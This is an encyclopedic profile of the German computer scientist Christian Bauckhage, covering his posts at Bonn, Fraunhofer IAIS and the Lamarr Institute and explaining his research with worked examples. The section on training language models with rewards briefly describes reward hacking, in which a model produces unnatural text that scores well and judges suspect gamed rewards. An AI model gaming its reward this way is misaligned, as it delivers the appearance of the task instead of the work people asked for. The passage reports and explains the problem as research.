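# Christian Bauckhage: career, research and public views on AI

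## Education, posts and institutions

Christian Bauckhage is a German computer scientist who works on pattern recognition, the study of how computers assign images, sounds, texts or other data to meaningful categories. He is professor of computer science at the University of Bonn and a director of the Lamarr Institute, a German research institute for machine learning and AI. He is also Lead Scientist for Machine Learning at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. The Lamarr Institute's *Speaker Line Up* for its July 2026 conference listed him under these titles.

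Bauckhage has published on machine learning, neural networks and language models. In machine learning, a program improves at a task by fitting itself to data instead of following only hand-written rules. Many machine learning methods use a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from their context and so can produce text. The bibliography in *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage*, his English profile at Fraunhofer IAIS, runs from pedestrian detection and internet memes in the 2010s to language models for financial reports in the 2020s.

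### Bielefeld, Toronto and Berlin

Bauckhage studied computer science and physics in Bielefeld and was a research intern in Grenoble at INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science. He received his doctorate in computer science from Bielefeld University in 2002, with a thesis on object recognition. The dates and places come from his official Lamarr Institute biography, *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage*.

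Before Bonn, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for Vision Research at York University in Toronto. He then became a senior scientist at Deutsche Telekom Laboratories in Berlin, the research arm of the German telephone company, where he worked on a system for finding experts. Short accounts of his career sometimes reverse the two posts, but the official biographies all put Toronto first, including the one in *Introducing the Leadership Team* from ML2R, the forerunner of the Lamarr Institute.

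None of these biographies gives years for York or Telekom, so both posts can only be placed between the doctorate in 2002 and the autumn of 2008. The Lamarr Institute lists the move to Toronto directly after the doctorate, which suggests 2002 but doesn't confirm it. The publication list in Bielefeld University's *Christian Bauckhage* includes several papers that he wrote with Bielefeld colleagues and published in 2004, one of them on game characters that learn by imitation. These papers don't show that he was still in Bielefeld, because researchers often keep publishing with old colleagues after they leave.

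### The double post in Bonn

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is a German applied research organisation whose central aim is to bring innovations and know-how into industry. Fraunhofer IAIS, one of its institutes, was formed in 2006 when two older institutes merged. It develops systems that analyse data and make large collections of information usable.

Bauckhage joined Fraunhofer IAIS in 2008. In the foreword to that year's annual report, *JahresBericht 2008*, the directors Thomas Christaller and Stefan Wrobel put the staff at more than 280 people, including students. The institute had a total budget of 18.6 million euros and earned 13.7 million from research and industry, so it depended heavily on externally funded projects. That year's projects included a direct-mail planning tool ordered by Deutsche Post, a method for detecting phishing e-mails and a search system for spoken words.

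An institute like this also needs longer-term research and doctoral students, and in Germany universities award the doctorates. The two usually cooperate through a joint appointment (*gemeinsame Berufung*), in which they agree on one person who holds a chair at the university and leads research at the institute. Bauckhage came to Bonn in this way. According to Christaller and Wrobel, he took charge of Multimedia Pattern Recognition at Fraunhofer IAIS in October 2008 and was at the same time professor of media informatics at the University of Bonn. A list of honours and appointments in the same annual report dates the professorship to November. The university's paperwork may explain the gap.

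The chair belonged to the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology (B-IT). Fraunhofer FIT's *Jahresbericht 2009* describes B-IT as a joint venture founded in 2003 by RWTH Aachen University, the University of Bonn, the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences and several Fraunhofer institutes. It offered English-language master's programmes, including one in media informatics, which probably explains the chair's original name. B-IT's *Multimedia Pattern Recognition* lists Bauckhage as group leader, with one address at the university and another at Fraunhofer IAIS.

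At the institute, his group worked on pattern recognition algorithms that identify words and speakers in speech, and that detect objects in pictures and video and separate them from their surroundings. The purpose was to let machines index audio and video archives too large for people to go through by hand.

It is less clear when Bauckhage became Lead Scientist for Machine Learning. ML2R's short biography dates both the title and his chair to 2008. But the annual report lists machine learning and multimedia pattern recognition as separate items among the six research priorities that Fraunhofer IAIS had just chosen. Bauckhage took over multimedia pattern recognition, so he probably received his present title later.

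Fraunhofer IAIS does not explain in Bauckhage's profile what a Lead Scientist is responsible for, but the role may be inferred from the institute's structure in 2008. Departments organised the daily work, and the organisation chart did not list him among their heads. The institute also had research priorities, and it wanted the groups behind them to have a clear profile, train students and doctoral candidates, and be active in their scientific communities. If the Lead Scientist's post grew out of this arrangement, its holder is responsible for the direction and quality of machine learning research at the institute, and much less for staff and budgets.

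The name of the chair has also changed. In 2008 it was media informatics. His page at the Science Media Center, *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage*, lists his position at the time of his last statement as "Medieninformatik/Mustererkennung" (media informatics and pattern recognition). The center is a German service that supplies journalists with expert comment. One of his statements there concerned AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, so the longer name probably dates from the late 2010s.

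More recent pages give different names. The German version of Fraunhofer IAIS's page *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage* used "Intelligente lernende Systeme" (intelligent learning systems) in October 2025, while the English version used "Pattern Recognition" in June 2026. The biographical text is otherwise almost the same in both languages, so the difference is more likely a loose translation than a renaming between the two dates. No official page records a formal change of name.

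Bauckhage and Wrobel head the university's Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab. According to the University of Bonn's *Information Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, the lab works closely with Fraunhofer IAIS and the Lamarr Institute. Bauckhage is also an associate member of PhenoRob, a large Bonn research programme on robotics for crop production, in which the lab handles data analysis and machine learning. The University of Bonn also describes a teaching project at the lab that adds practical engineering exercises to theory courses and aims to publish the materials for other lecturers to reuse.

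The RTO Innovation Summit's *Christian Bauckhage*, an undated speaker biography, also lists him as Scientific Director of the Fraunhofer Center for Machine Learning at Fraunhofer IAIS. His biographies from 2026 omit this title, so it may be a past post. ML2R lists Wrobel as director of a "Fraunhofer Research Center Machine Learning", which is apparently the same body. If so, Bauckhage would have led its science under Wrobel's overall direction.

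### From ML2R to the Lamarr Institute

The Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R) started in October 2018. Germany's federal research ministry initiated it as one of four planned centres across the country and funded it, at first for four years. TU Dortmund University, the University of Bonn, Fraunhofer IAIS and the Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics (Fraunhofer IML) in Dortmund ran it. The centre was set up because, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's launch press release, *Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr ML2R*, Germany had too few leading researchers and trained specialists, and companies often lacked well-prepared data and needed technology they could understand and trust.

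The centre's research had three parts. The first aimed at decisions that people can follow and check, and the second at machine learning on small devices such as phones and sensors. The third added logical knowledge to learning systems so that they would give reliable results even from small or uncertain data sets. This part is closest to Bauckhage's own work on informed machine learning, which means learning from both data and separately supplied prior knowledge.

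Wrobel and the Dortmund computer scientist Katharina Morik headed ML2R as its spokespersons. ML2R lists Bauckhage under "Representatives of the Partners", next to Michael ten Hompel, the managing director of Fraunhofer IML. Bauckhage in effect represented the University of Bonn, whose address appears in his entry, since Morik came from TU Dortmund and Wrobel also led Fraunhofer IAIS. Each of the four partners thus had one person in the leadership.

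On 1 July 2022 ML2R became the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. After an international panel of experts evaluated the centre favourably, the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia replaced its temporary project money with permanent institutional funding. The same step made five university-based AI centres in Germany permanent. The partners stayed the same. The Lamarr Institute (2022) announced that Bauckhage, previously a partner representative, would be one of its four directors, with Wrobel, Morik and ten Hompel.

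The Lamarr Institute officially opened on 29 September 2022 at Schloss Birlinghoven, the seat of Fraunhofer IAIS. At the opening, it put its funding at about 126 million euros, "initially until 2028" (Lamarr Institute, 2022), so although the funding is permanent, the two governments had fixed the amount only for the first years. The money was to pay for eleven new professorships in Dortmund and Bonn and to support 32 existing ones, with more than 100 research assistants by 2023. The founders named the institute after Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film actress who invented a method of secure radio transmission with the composer George Antheil during the Second World War.

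The institute's research programme, called "Triangular AI", combines data, knowledge and context. A triangular AI system learns from data but also uses expert knowledge and information about the situation in which it has to work. The University of Bonn's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) lists the hoped-for benefits as lower use of resources and results that are more robust and easier to explain.

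Bauckhage has remained a director of the Lamarr Institute since its founding, though its leadership has otherwise changed. By September 2025 the institute listed Bauckhage, Wrobel and Jakob Rehof as directors and ten Hompel as deputy director, and no longer listed Morik. Some biographies call Bauckhage "director" and others "co-director", but both titles refer to the same post.

His three main titles did not change in 2026. The July line-up lists all three, and in late November the Lamarr Institute's home page, *Leading International Research on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, still presented him as director, next to his statement that good research lasts only if the training of young scientists is equally good. The institute has added multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and interact, to its description of his research, which already included quantum computing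 and learning systems that combine data with knowledge.

### Editing, reviewing and the AI Think Tank

Bauckhage has written or co-written more than 200 publications and is co-inventor of four patents, including one from 2020 for a method and device that determine how an object has deformed. He is an associate editor of *Pattern Recognition* and *IEEE Transactions on Games*, a role that involves finding reviewers for submitted papers and recommending a decision on each.

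He also regularly serves as a reviewer or area chair at conferences. An area chair supervises the reviewers for a group of submissions and weighs their reports. The Lamarr Institute lists six conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the largest in machine learning. This work matters more in computer science than in most subjects because computer scientists publish much of their best research at conferences rather than in journals.

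In 2024 Bauckhage's university, the University of Bonn, set up an AI Think Tank as part of its Digital Strategy, and he became its speaker. In the university's interview *AI is a Must-Have for Anyone Who Wants to Do Top-Level Research* (September 2025), he described a group of more than 20 people from computer science, law, medicine, philosophy, linguistics, the administration and the university's IT service. The Rectorate, which governs the university, had asked them for recommendations on how to deal with AI.

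The group's lawyers concentrated on privacy, data protection and liability, while the philosophers wanted to look at ethics and at what intelligence is. Bauckhage placed himself among the optimists. He spoke of the group's work partly in the past tense, although the university's note beside the interview describes the recommendations as still in progress. The July 2026 conference biography does not mention the post, but it is too short for the omission to show that he has given it up.

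## Recognising objects, finding experts and summarising data

Bauckhage began publishing in 1998, with work on how a computer can recognise objects that someone has just built from a children's wooden construction kit. His doctoral thesis, *A structural framework for assembly modeling and recognition* (2002), is part of this work. Over the following decade he moved on to computer games, body shapes, expert search and very large data tables.

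### Recognising wooden assemblies

The Bielefeld group wanted a vision system that could supervise a construction task. Schomann's (2007) seminar slides, *Grammatiken zur Beschreibung und Erkennung mechanischer Konstrukte*, describe the setting as a game in which an instructor gives orders and a constructor has to connect them with the parts on the table, work out what the instructor intends and find a workable sequence of actions. A camera system can easily find single bolts and bars, but recognising them is harder once someone has screwed them together, because the result may be an object that nobody has built before.

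A program that recognised objects by comparing them with a stored catalogue would soon need an enormous one. If every object has one bolt, one of two kinds of nut and up to three parts in between, each of one of four kinds, there are already 170 possible sequences, and builders also screw finished objects onto one another. Sagerer, Bauckhage and colleagues (2002), in *Structure and Process*, considered it practically impossible to model every assembly explicitly if the system had to handle more than exactly specified tasks.

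In *Modeling and Recognition of Assembled Objects*, Bauckhage, Kummert and Sagerer (1998) avoided the catalogue by using a semantic network, a diagram in which nodes stand for concepts and links stand for relations such as "is a part of". Their network was cyclic, so a path along the links can lead back to the concept where it started. A part of an assembly may itself be an assembly, and this loop lets one simple network cover every object that the kit permits.

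Bauckhage, Kronenberg and colleagues (2000) then used a grammar for the same purpose in *Grammars and discourse theory to describe and recognize mechanical assemblies*. A grammar can generate infinitely many sentences from a few rules because a clause may contain another clause. The researchers took their syntactic methods from discourse theory, which studies how sentences combine into longer texts, and gave a criterion for deriving recursive rules, in which the definition of an assembly contains an assembly. They thought existing techniques, such as computer-aided design models and graphs, lacked the flexibility, generality or ease needed to watch real construction work.

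A small grammar from Schomann's slides illustrates the method, though the rules in the thesis may differ. Capitals mark roles and small letters mark physical parts:

- ASSEMBLY → BOLT NUT, or BOLT MISC NUT
- BOLT → bolt, or ASSEMBLY
- NUT → cube, or rhombus, or ASSEMBLY
- MISC → bar, rim, ring, socket or ASSEMBLY, and any of these may have a further MISC after it

The roles describe what an object does in the construction. A finished object can act as a BOLT if a bolt sticks out of it, and as a NUT if it has a free threaded hole.

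Suppose the camera shows a bolt that passes through a bar into a cube. The program first labels the three parts and then gives each one a role: the bolt is a BOLT, the bar a MISC and the cube a NUT. The sequence BOLT MISC NUT matches a rule for ASSEMBLY, so the program groups the parts:

ASSEMBLY (BOLT: bolt 1, MISC: bar, NUT: cube)

The builder now drives a second bolt into another side of the cube. The program finds a second small group, ASSEMBLY (BOLT: bolt 2, NUT: cube), which shares the cube with the first. Schomann defines a joining operation for such cases. The program takes the cube out of the new group and puts the whole earlier group in its place:

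ASSEMBLY (BOLT: bolt 2, NUT: ASSEMBLY (BOLT: bolt 1, MISC: bar, NUT: cube))

This structural description records the parts and how they fit together. The program can compare it with stored descriptions to check whether the object is already known. The program stops searching for further groups when it has accounted for every part or when it fails to join the groups it has found.

The method depends heavily on which parts are visible to the camera. If a hand or another part hides the bolt in the first example, no rule applies and the program finds no assembly. A hidden bar is arguably worse, because the bolt and the cube alone still match the rule BOLT NUT, and the program returns a grammatical description of the wrong object. Schomann showed a case in which the program missed the lower bar of an object. A small change to the algorithm let it guess a subassembly during the analysis, but Schomann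 still considered faulty image recognition an unsolved problem.

Schomann also warns that the grammar generates more objects than anyone can build. For example, its rules permit fifty bars on a single bolt, but no bolt in the kit is long enough to hold them. The rules also don't specify which hole of the bar the bolt goes through, so two objects with different shapes can have the same description.

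The Bielefeld group added other sources of information to deal with such gaps. In *Incorporating Process Knowledge into Object Recognition for Assemblies*, Braun, Fritsch and Sagerer (2001) had the program follow the construction process. If a bolt, a bar and a cube have just disappeared from the table, the new object probably contains all three, even if some are hidden from the camera. Sagerer and colleagues connected the system to a spoken dialogue module that helped settle ambiguous cases. In *3D Assembly Recognition by Matching Functional Subparts*, Bauckhage, Wachsmuth and Sagerer (2001) generated graphs of the connections between parts and used stereo images to reconstruct the objects in three dimensions.

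### Learned game characters and the York work on gait

In 2003 Bauckhage began to apply pattern recognition to behaviour. In *Learning human-like opponent behavior for interactive computer games*, Bauckhage, Thurau and Sagerer (2003) noted that game companies still programmed opponents with techniques about 30 years old. They treated a character's behaviour as a function that maps the current state of the game to a reaction, and showed with a popular commercial game that neural networks can learn such functions from observation. Christian Thurau continued this research in a doctoral thesis that Bauckhage supervised, *Behavior Acquisition in Artificial Agents* (2006).

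Hidden parts are not a problem in games, because the recorded network traffic of a match contains each player's position, movements and equipment, so the program needs no camera. *Learning Human Behavior from Analyzing Activities in Virtual Environments* (Bauckhage, Gorman and colleagues, 2007) used such recordings from Quake II, a shooting game in which players fight one another and collect weapons, armour and other items.

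Their program first builds a simple map by grouping the places a human player visited into clusters and recording which clusters the player moved between. It also records what the player was carrying, since a badly armed player heads for different items than a well-armed one. The program then uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that score well. The reward rises along each path the human took, so the artificial character follows similar paths when it has similar equipment. A separate probability model chooses the movements along the way, such as jumps, based on what the human did between the same points.

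To test the result, the researchers showed people 45 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in 15 groups of three. The clips showed human players, imitation characters or Gladiator, a well-regarded rule-based character. Respondents rated each clip on a five-point scale from "human" to "artificial". Twenty people completed the survey, which gave 900 ratings.

The researchers turned the ratings into a believability index. They scored each rating from 0 for "artificial" to 1 for "human" and multiplied it by the respondent's gaming experience as a fraction of the highest level. "Probably human" from someone who plays weekly, the fourth of five levels, scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The index was 0.69 for the humans, 0.69 for the imitation characters and 0.35 for Gladiator. The researchers read these values as percentages, which isn't strictly valid because of the experience weighting, but the unweighted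 classifications were similar. Respondents judged both human and imitation clips to be human in about 68 per cent of cases, and Gladiator clips in about 37 per cent.

The survey had only twenty respondents, who came through the mailing lists of colleges in Ireland and Germany. They watched the characters rather than playing against them, and a player who fights the same opponent for an hour has many more chances to notice something odd. Within these limits, the comparison was careful. All characters had the same appearance and name, the clips appeared in random order, and all but two of the imitation characters had learned from different human recordings than those in the survey. The gap between the imitation characters and Gladiator was also large.

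At York University, Bauckhage worked with the vision researcher John Tsotsos on recognising shapes. In *Detecting Abnormal Gait*, Bauckhage, Tsotsos and Bunn (2005) used video to tell whether a person was walking normally. Most earlier research on gait had tried to identify people. Their method fits a regular grid to the person's silhouette and describes the shape by the positions of the grid points. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes, then separates normal from abnormal movement. The method detected wavering, faltering and falling reliably across different people without tracking their limbs.

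Many methods for mapping a grid onto a silhouette fail when the shape has holes, such as the gap between arm and body when a person has a hand on the hip. In *Bounding box splitting for robust shape classification*, Bauckhage and Tsotsos (2005) presented a fast method that works for shapes with or without holes.

### Spree and the search for experts

At Deutsche Telekom Laboratories, Bauckhage helped develop Spree, a system that finds people who can answer a question. Ordinary search engines look for documents, but much of what people know isn't written down. *An Intelligent Knowledge Sharing System for Web Communities* (Bauckhage, Alpcan and colleagues, 2007) describes a search engine for company intranets and online communities that passes each question in real time to another user who knows the subject.

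*An Efficient Ontology-Based Expert Peering System* (Alpcan, Bauckhage and Agarwal, 2007) describes how a system can match questions with experts. The system holds a tree of topics, in which broad subjects branch into narrower ones. Each user's expertise corresponds to a part of this tree, and so does each question. The system looks for the user whose part of the tree best matches the question's part.

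Comparing trees directly can take a lot of computing time. The method therefore puts all topics of the tree in a fixed order, which turns each part of the tree into a list of numbers. The system can then compare two lists with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers position by position and adds up the results.

In a made-up example, the topics are computers, networks, databases and cooking, in that order. Networks and databases are branches of computers. A question about a failing wireless connection belongs under computers and networks, so its list is (1, 1, 0, 0).

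| User | Topics | List | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | computers, networks | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Ben | computers, databases | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Clara | cooking | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| David | all four | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |

Anna correctly scores higher than Ben. Ben still gets some credit because his field and the question share the broader topic of computers, and he would be a sensible second choice if Anna were away. A search for the word "networks" alone would give him the same score as Clara. A weakness of the plain dot product is that a user who claims every topic, as David does, scores as well as the specialist. A common remedy is to divide each score by the geometric length of the user's list. Anna's score then becomes 2/√2, or about 1.41, and David's becomes 2/2 = 1.

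Alpcan and colleagues ran extensive experiments with different settings, found the approach efficient and called the results promising. Bauckhage and colleagues also reported that the complete system was efficient and robust in tests. Speed matters because the service relays questions while the user waits, and the dot product takes little computation even with many users. Whether the chosen experts reply and give helpful answers depends on the community as much as on the matching.

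### Simplex volume maximisation

In Bonn, Bauckhage worked with Thurau and the computer scientist Kristian Kersting on summarising tables too large for the usual methods. Such a table, X, has a column for each item, such as a photograph or a player, and a row for each measured property. Matrix factorisation approximates it by the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ WH

If X has m rows and n columns, W has m rows and k columns, and H has k rows and n columns. The user chooses k, which is usually small. The k columns of W are model items, and each column of H contains the weights for mixing them to approximate one original item. With a thousand properties, a million items and k = 10, X has a billion entries, while W and H together have about ten million.

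The many versions of matrix factorisation differ in how they choose W. One popular version, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no entry below zero. Thurau, Kersting and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Convex non-negative matrix factorization for massive datasets* that analysts often interpret the columns of W in this version as the centres of clusters. A centre is a kind of average, so it may not resemble any real item.

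In *Yes we can*, Thurau, Kersting and Bauckhage (2010) built W from extreme items instead. They introduced simplex volume maximisation, which picks real columns of X that lie as far apart as possible. These columns form the corners of a simplex (a line segment for two corners, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four). The method adds one corner at a time and tries to maximise the volume, so that the simplex encloses most of the remaining data. Every item inside the simplex is an exact mixture of the corners, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

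Five invented game players, with their weekly hours of fighting and exploring, are enough for an example in two dimensions:

| Player | Fighting | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 3 |

The program can start anywhere, say at E. The player farthest from E is B, and the player farthest from B is C, at a distance of 10. B and C become the first two corners. To find the third, the program calculates the area of the triangle each remaining player would form with B and C. The area is 24 for A, 7 for D and 6 for E, so A becomes the third corner.

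The columns of W are now A, who hardly plays; B, who only fights; and C, who only explores. E lies inside the triangle and is exactly one quarter A, one quarter B and one half C, since ¼ × 8 = 2 hours of fighting and ½ × 6 = 3 hours of exploring. D lies outside. The nearest point of the triangle is 52 per cent B and 48 per cent C, which gives 4.16 hours of fighting and 2.88 of exploring. This is 1.4 away from D's true values, which is why the formula uses ≈.

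An analyst can understand these results without further processing, because each column of W is a player whose records anyone can look up. The average of the five players, 3 hours of fighting and 2.6 of exploring, is harder to interpret and hides the difference between fighters and explorers. However, because the method selects extreme players, the data need checking first. If a typing error gave one player 500 hours a week, the method would almost certainly choose that player as a corner.

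Simplex volume maximisation is also fast. It takes linear time, so doubling the number of items only doubles the work, whereas comparing every item with every other would quadruple it. Thurau published a free implementation, *PyMF Simplex Volume Maximization* (2010), which uses four corners and straight-line distance by default.

The group also tested a related method, convex-hull factorisation, which takes its model items from the outer boundary of the data. Thurau and colleagues applied it to 750,000 entries from the computer science bibliography DBLP, four million images, and 150 million votes on guilds, the player associations in the online game World of Warcraft. It compared well with an earlier convex method in speed and in the accuracy of the approximation.

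Kersting, Bauckhage and colleagues (2012) report in *Matrix Factorization as Search* that simplex volume maximisation had been useful for analysing games, social media and plants. The plant research used hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light for each pixel, including some the eye cannot see. Each pixel becomes a column of X, and an extreme column might be the spectrum of a healthy leaf or a dry one. The other pixels are mixtures of these extremes, so a growing share of "dry leaf" could indicate stress. The bibliographic database CSAuthors lists, among Bauckhage's 2012 publications, a paper on predicting drought stress from such images before symptoms appear.

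The same database lists a 2012 study of how players lose interest in a game, which used the distribution of total playing times. Such data can show that interest is falling faster even when fewer people quit. For example, if 1,000 people start a game, 400 stop within ten hours and another 300 stop in the next ten, the share of remaining players who leave rises from 40 per cent (400 of 1,000) to 50 per cent (300 of 600).

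## Prior knowledge, language models and quantum computing

Three subjects stand out in Bauckhage's research since about 2018: language models, quantum computing for data analysis, and adding prior knowledge to machine learning. He did nearly all of this work with others. On papers about prior knowledge and language models, he usually appears near the end of a long author list, where computer scientists tend to put supervisors and senior colleagues. He is more often the first author of the quantum computing papers, so those probably contain more of his own ideas.

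### Informed machine learning

Simplex volume maximisation and the other methods for large tables learn from data alone. Informed machine learning also uses prior knowledge, such as a law of physics. Prior knowledge helps most when data are scarce. Researchers must take it from a source independent of the data, express it formally, for example as an equation, and build it explicitly into the learning process. Labelling photographs by hand doesn't count as informed machine learning, because the labeller's knowledge is already part of the data.

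Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed a large number of such methods. Bauckhage is thirteenth of the fourteen authors. Von Rueden and colleagues published the journal version in 2023, and in the same year the lead author completed a doctoral thesis on the subject under his supervision, von Rüden's *Informed Machine Learning* (2023). The survey sorts the methods by three questions:

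- Where does the knowledge come from? It may be scientific knowledge, everyday knowledge (a bird has feathers and can fly) or the experience of specialists such as doctors and engineers.
- How do researchers represent it? The survey has eight forms: algebraic equations, differential equations, simulation results, spatial invariances (an object stays the same when someone turns it), logic rules, knowledge graphs, probabilistic relations and human feedback.
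- Where does it enter the learning process? Researchers can add it to the training data, build it into the structure of the model, change the learning algorithm, or use it to check the finished model.

For example, simulated street scenes can add to a self-driving car's training data, and a street map can show whether the trained system has mistaken a building for a road.

One common approach takes a scientific law, writes it as an equation or inequality and adds it to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

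loss = λₗ · (error on the labelled data) + λᵣ · (penalty for complexity) + λₖ · (violation of the knowledge)

The three λs are weights that the researcher chooses. One of the survey's examples is a program that predicts water temperatures in a lake. Temperature determines density, and deeper water must be at least as dense as the water above it. If d₁ is a smaller depth than d₂, the densities ρ must satisfy ρ(d₁) ≤ ρ(d₂). A suitable penalty is

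max(0, ρ(d₁) − ρ(d₂))

which is zero when the prediction obeys the law and grows with the size of the violation.

Suppose the program's temperatures imply a density of 999.2 kilograms per cubic metre at 5 metres and 998.9 at 10 metres. A sensor at 5 metres measures 999.0, and there is no sensor at 10 metres. The squared error on the data is 0.2² = 0.04, and the violation is 0.3. With λₗ = 1, λₖ = 2 and no complexity penalty, the loss is 0.04 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.64. If the program changes both densities to 999.1, the loss falls to 0.01. The penalty has corrected the prediction at 10 metres without a measurement there, which is how such methods can work with less data.

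The weight λₖ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the law has little effect, and if it is too large, the program may satisfy the law but fit the measurements poorly. Von Rueden and colleagues list this balance as an open problem of the approach.

Researchers hope that prior knowledge will make predictions more accurate when there is little data, more reliable under new conditions and consistent with known laws, and that it will sometimes make models easier to explain. It was unclear how much prior knowledge helps in general, because most researchers had tested one method on one application. Von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage therefore ran a controlled experiment in *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?* (2023). They trained a small neural network to sort points on a plane into three classes. The prior knowledge consisted of typical examples of each class, comparable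 to the official drawing of a traffic sign. The researchers moved these examples away from the data in small steps, varied the number of training points from 10 to 300 and repeated each training run ten times.

Knowledge close to the training data improved accuracy the most on similar test data. For test data from a different distribution, the most helpful knowledge was far from the training data and close to the test data. For example, a traffic-sign program trained on photographs taken in sunshine but later used in winter would gain most from knowledge about signs in snow.

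The experiment also suggests that knowledge far from the cases of interest helps little. The researchers could measure this distance only because they had generated the data themselves. In a real application, the true relationship is unknown, so nobody can calculate in advance how far the knowledge is from it. The knowledge in this experiment also consisted of sample points, and extra points near the test data unsurprisingly help. The result may not hold when the knowledge is a physical law included in the loss function.

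### Training language models with rewards

Human feedback, one of the survey's eight forms of knowledge, is central to the work by Bauckhage that comes closest to training language models on human preferences. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) examined whether reinforcement learning was practical for this purpose. Bauckhage is the sixth of eight authors, several of them from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2023.

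In supervised training, a language model learns to reproduce example texts. In reinforcement learning it writes its own text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and receives a score at the end. The score can come from a formula or from a second model that has learned which texts people prefer. This is useful because judging a text is usually easier than writing a perfect one. However, a model can also find nonsense that scores well, a problem known as reward hacking. The usual protection is to subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from its original behaviour:

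adjusted reward = reward − β · (distance from the original model)

At the time, researchers had few public tools for such training, and many considered it unstable. Ramamurthy and colleagues released a free software library, RL4LMs, with four learning algorithms and 16 measures that could serve as rewards or tests. They also built a benchmark, GRUE, with seven tasks: continuing a film review, writing a sentence from given words, summarising news, describing a table, translating, answering questions about a story, and making conversation.

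Their new algorithm, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), reduces the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model can choose from. GPT-2, one of the models they trained, normally chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every step, far more than the number of moves in most games. NLPO extends PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by blocking unlikely tokens. It ranks the tokens by the probability that a slightly older copy of the model assigns to them, then allows only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90 per cent.

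Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and the copy gives "great" a probability of 50 per cent, "good" 30, "dull" 15, "of" 3 and "purple" 2. The first two words reach 80 per cent and the third brings the total to 95, so NLPO keeps "great", "good" and "dull" and sets the probability of the others to zero. The model then tries only plausible words. The algorithm occasionally replaces the copy with a newer one, so the permitted words change as the model learns.

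In the film review task, the model had to continue a review as positively as possible. A separate classifier scored the sentiment, and perplexity measured how hard the text was for a language model to predict, with lower values meaning more natural text.

| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
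| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 |
| PPO without the distance penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the distance penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

Both reinforcement learning methods, PPO and NLPO, beat supervised training here, but the difference between them is small. The last two rows show reward hacking. Without the penalty, the sentiment score rises sharply and the language becomes less natural.

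Ramamurthy and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is generally better than supervised training at matching human preferences. Their results support this mainly for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. By automatic measures, this combination beat supervised training alone on six of the seven tasks, while reinforcement learning alone did so on two. Human judges, who rated outputs for five of the tasks, put supervised training followed by NLPO first overall. But they rated supervised training alone at least as highly as the combination with PPO, which had scored better on the automatic measures. The researchers suspected reward hacking that only people had noticed.

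Reinforcement learning also needed fewer examples and smaller models. On the film reviews, reinforcement learning with a learned reward did better than supervised training with five times as much data. In describing tables, a model with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) outperformed supervised models with more than three billion.

The researchers also tested direct human feedback by training a reward model on comparisons of 417 pairs of sentences, each judged by three people. New judges preferred the output of the system trained with this reward in 682 cases, about 54 per cent, and the output of the system trained with a standard formula in 587. The difference was small but statistically significant.

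The field has since moved to newer algorithms. *GRASP* (2026), for example, uses group relative policy optimisation, which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, to train a small model to anonymise text. The model is also trained to assess how much private information its rewrites still reveal and how well they keep the meaning.

### Financial reports and anonymised text

Much of Bauckhage's applied work on language concerns auditing. Auditors check every year whether a company's report contains all the information that an accounting standard requires. His colleagues had earlier built a tool, Automated List Inspection, that recommends passages of a report for each requirement. *Improving Zero-Shot Text Matching for Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2023) extends this to requirements the system has not seen in training. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT,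 turns passages and requirements into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Comparing the lists gives candidate matches, much as Spree matched questions with experts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then examines these candidates.

After finding the right passage, an auditor still has to decide whether it satisfies the requirement. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025), first presented at a conference in 2023, covers this step. The researchers gave the model a requirement and numbered lines from a report, and allowed four answers: "yes", "no", "unclear" when context was missing, and "not applicable". In another version, the model had to explain its decision on each part of the requirement and cite the relevant lines so that an auditor could check them. The prompt also told the model that it had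 perfect knowledge of German accounting rules, although telling it so does not give it that knowledge. Bauckhage co-authored both papers but was not the lead author.

Financial and medical documents often contain names that a company may not want to send to an outside language model. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured how removing these names affects a model's performance. Bauckhage is fifth of six authors. Their tool replaces each name with a label and a number, so "London" becomes LOC-1 wherever it appears and "Berlin" becomes LOC-2. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without anonymization, and put the original names back into the answers before scoring them.

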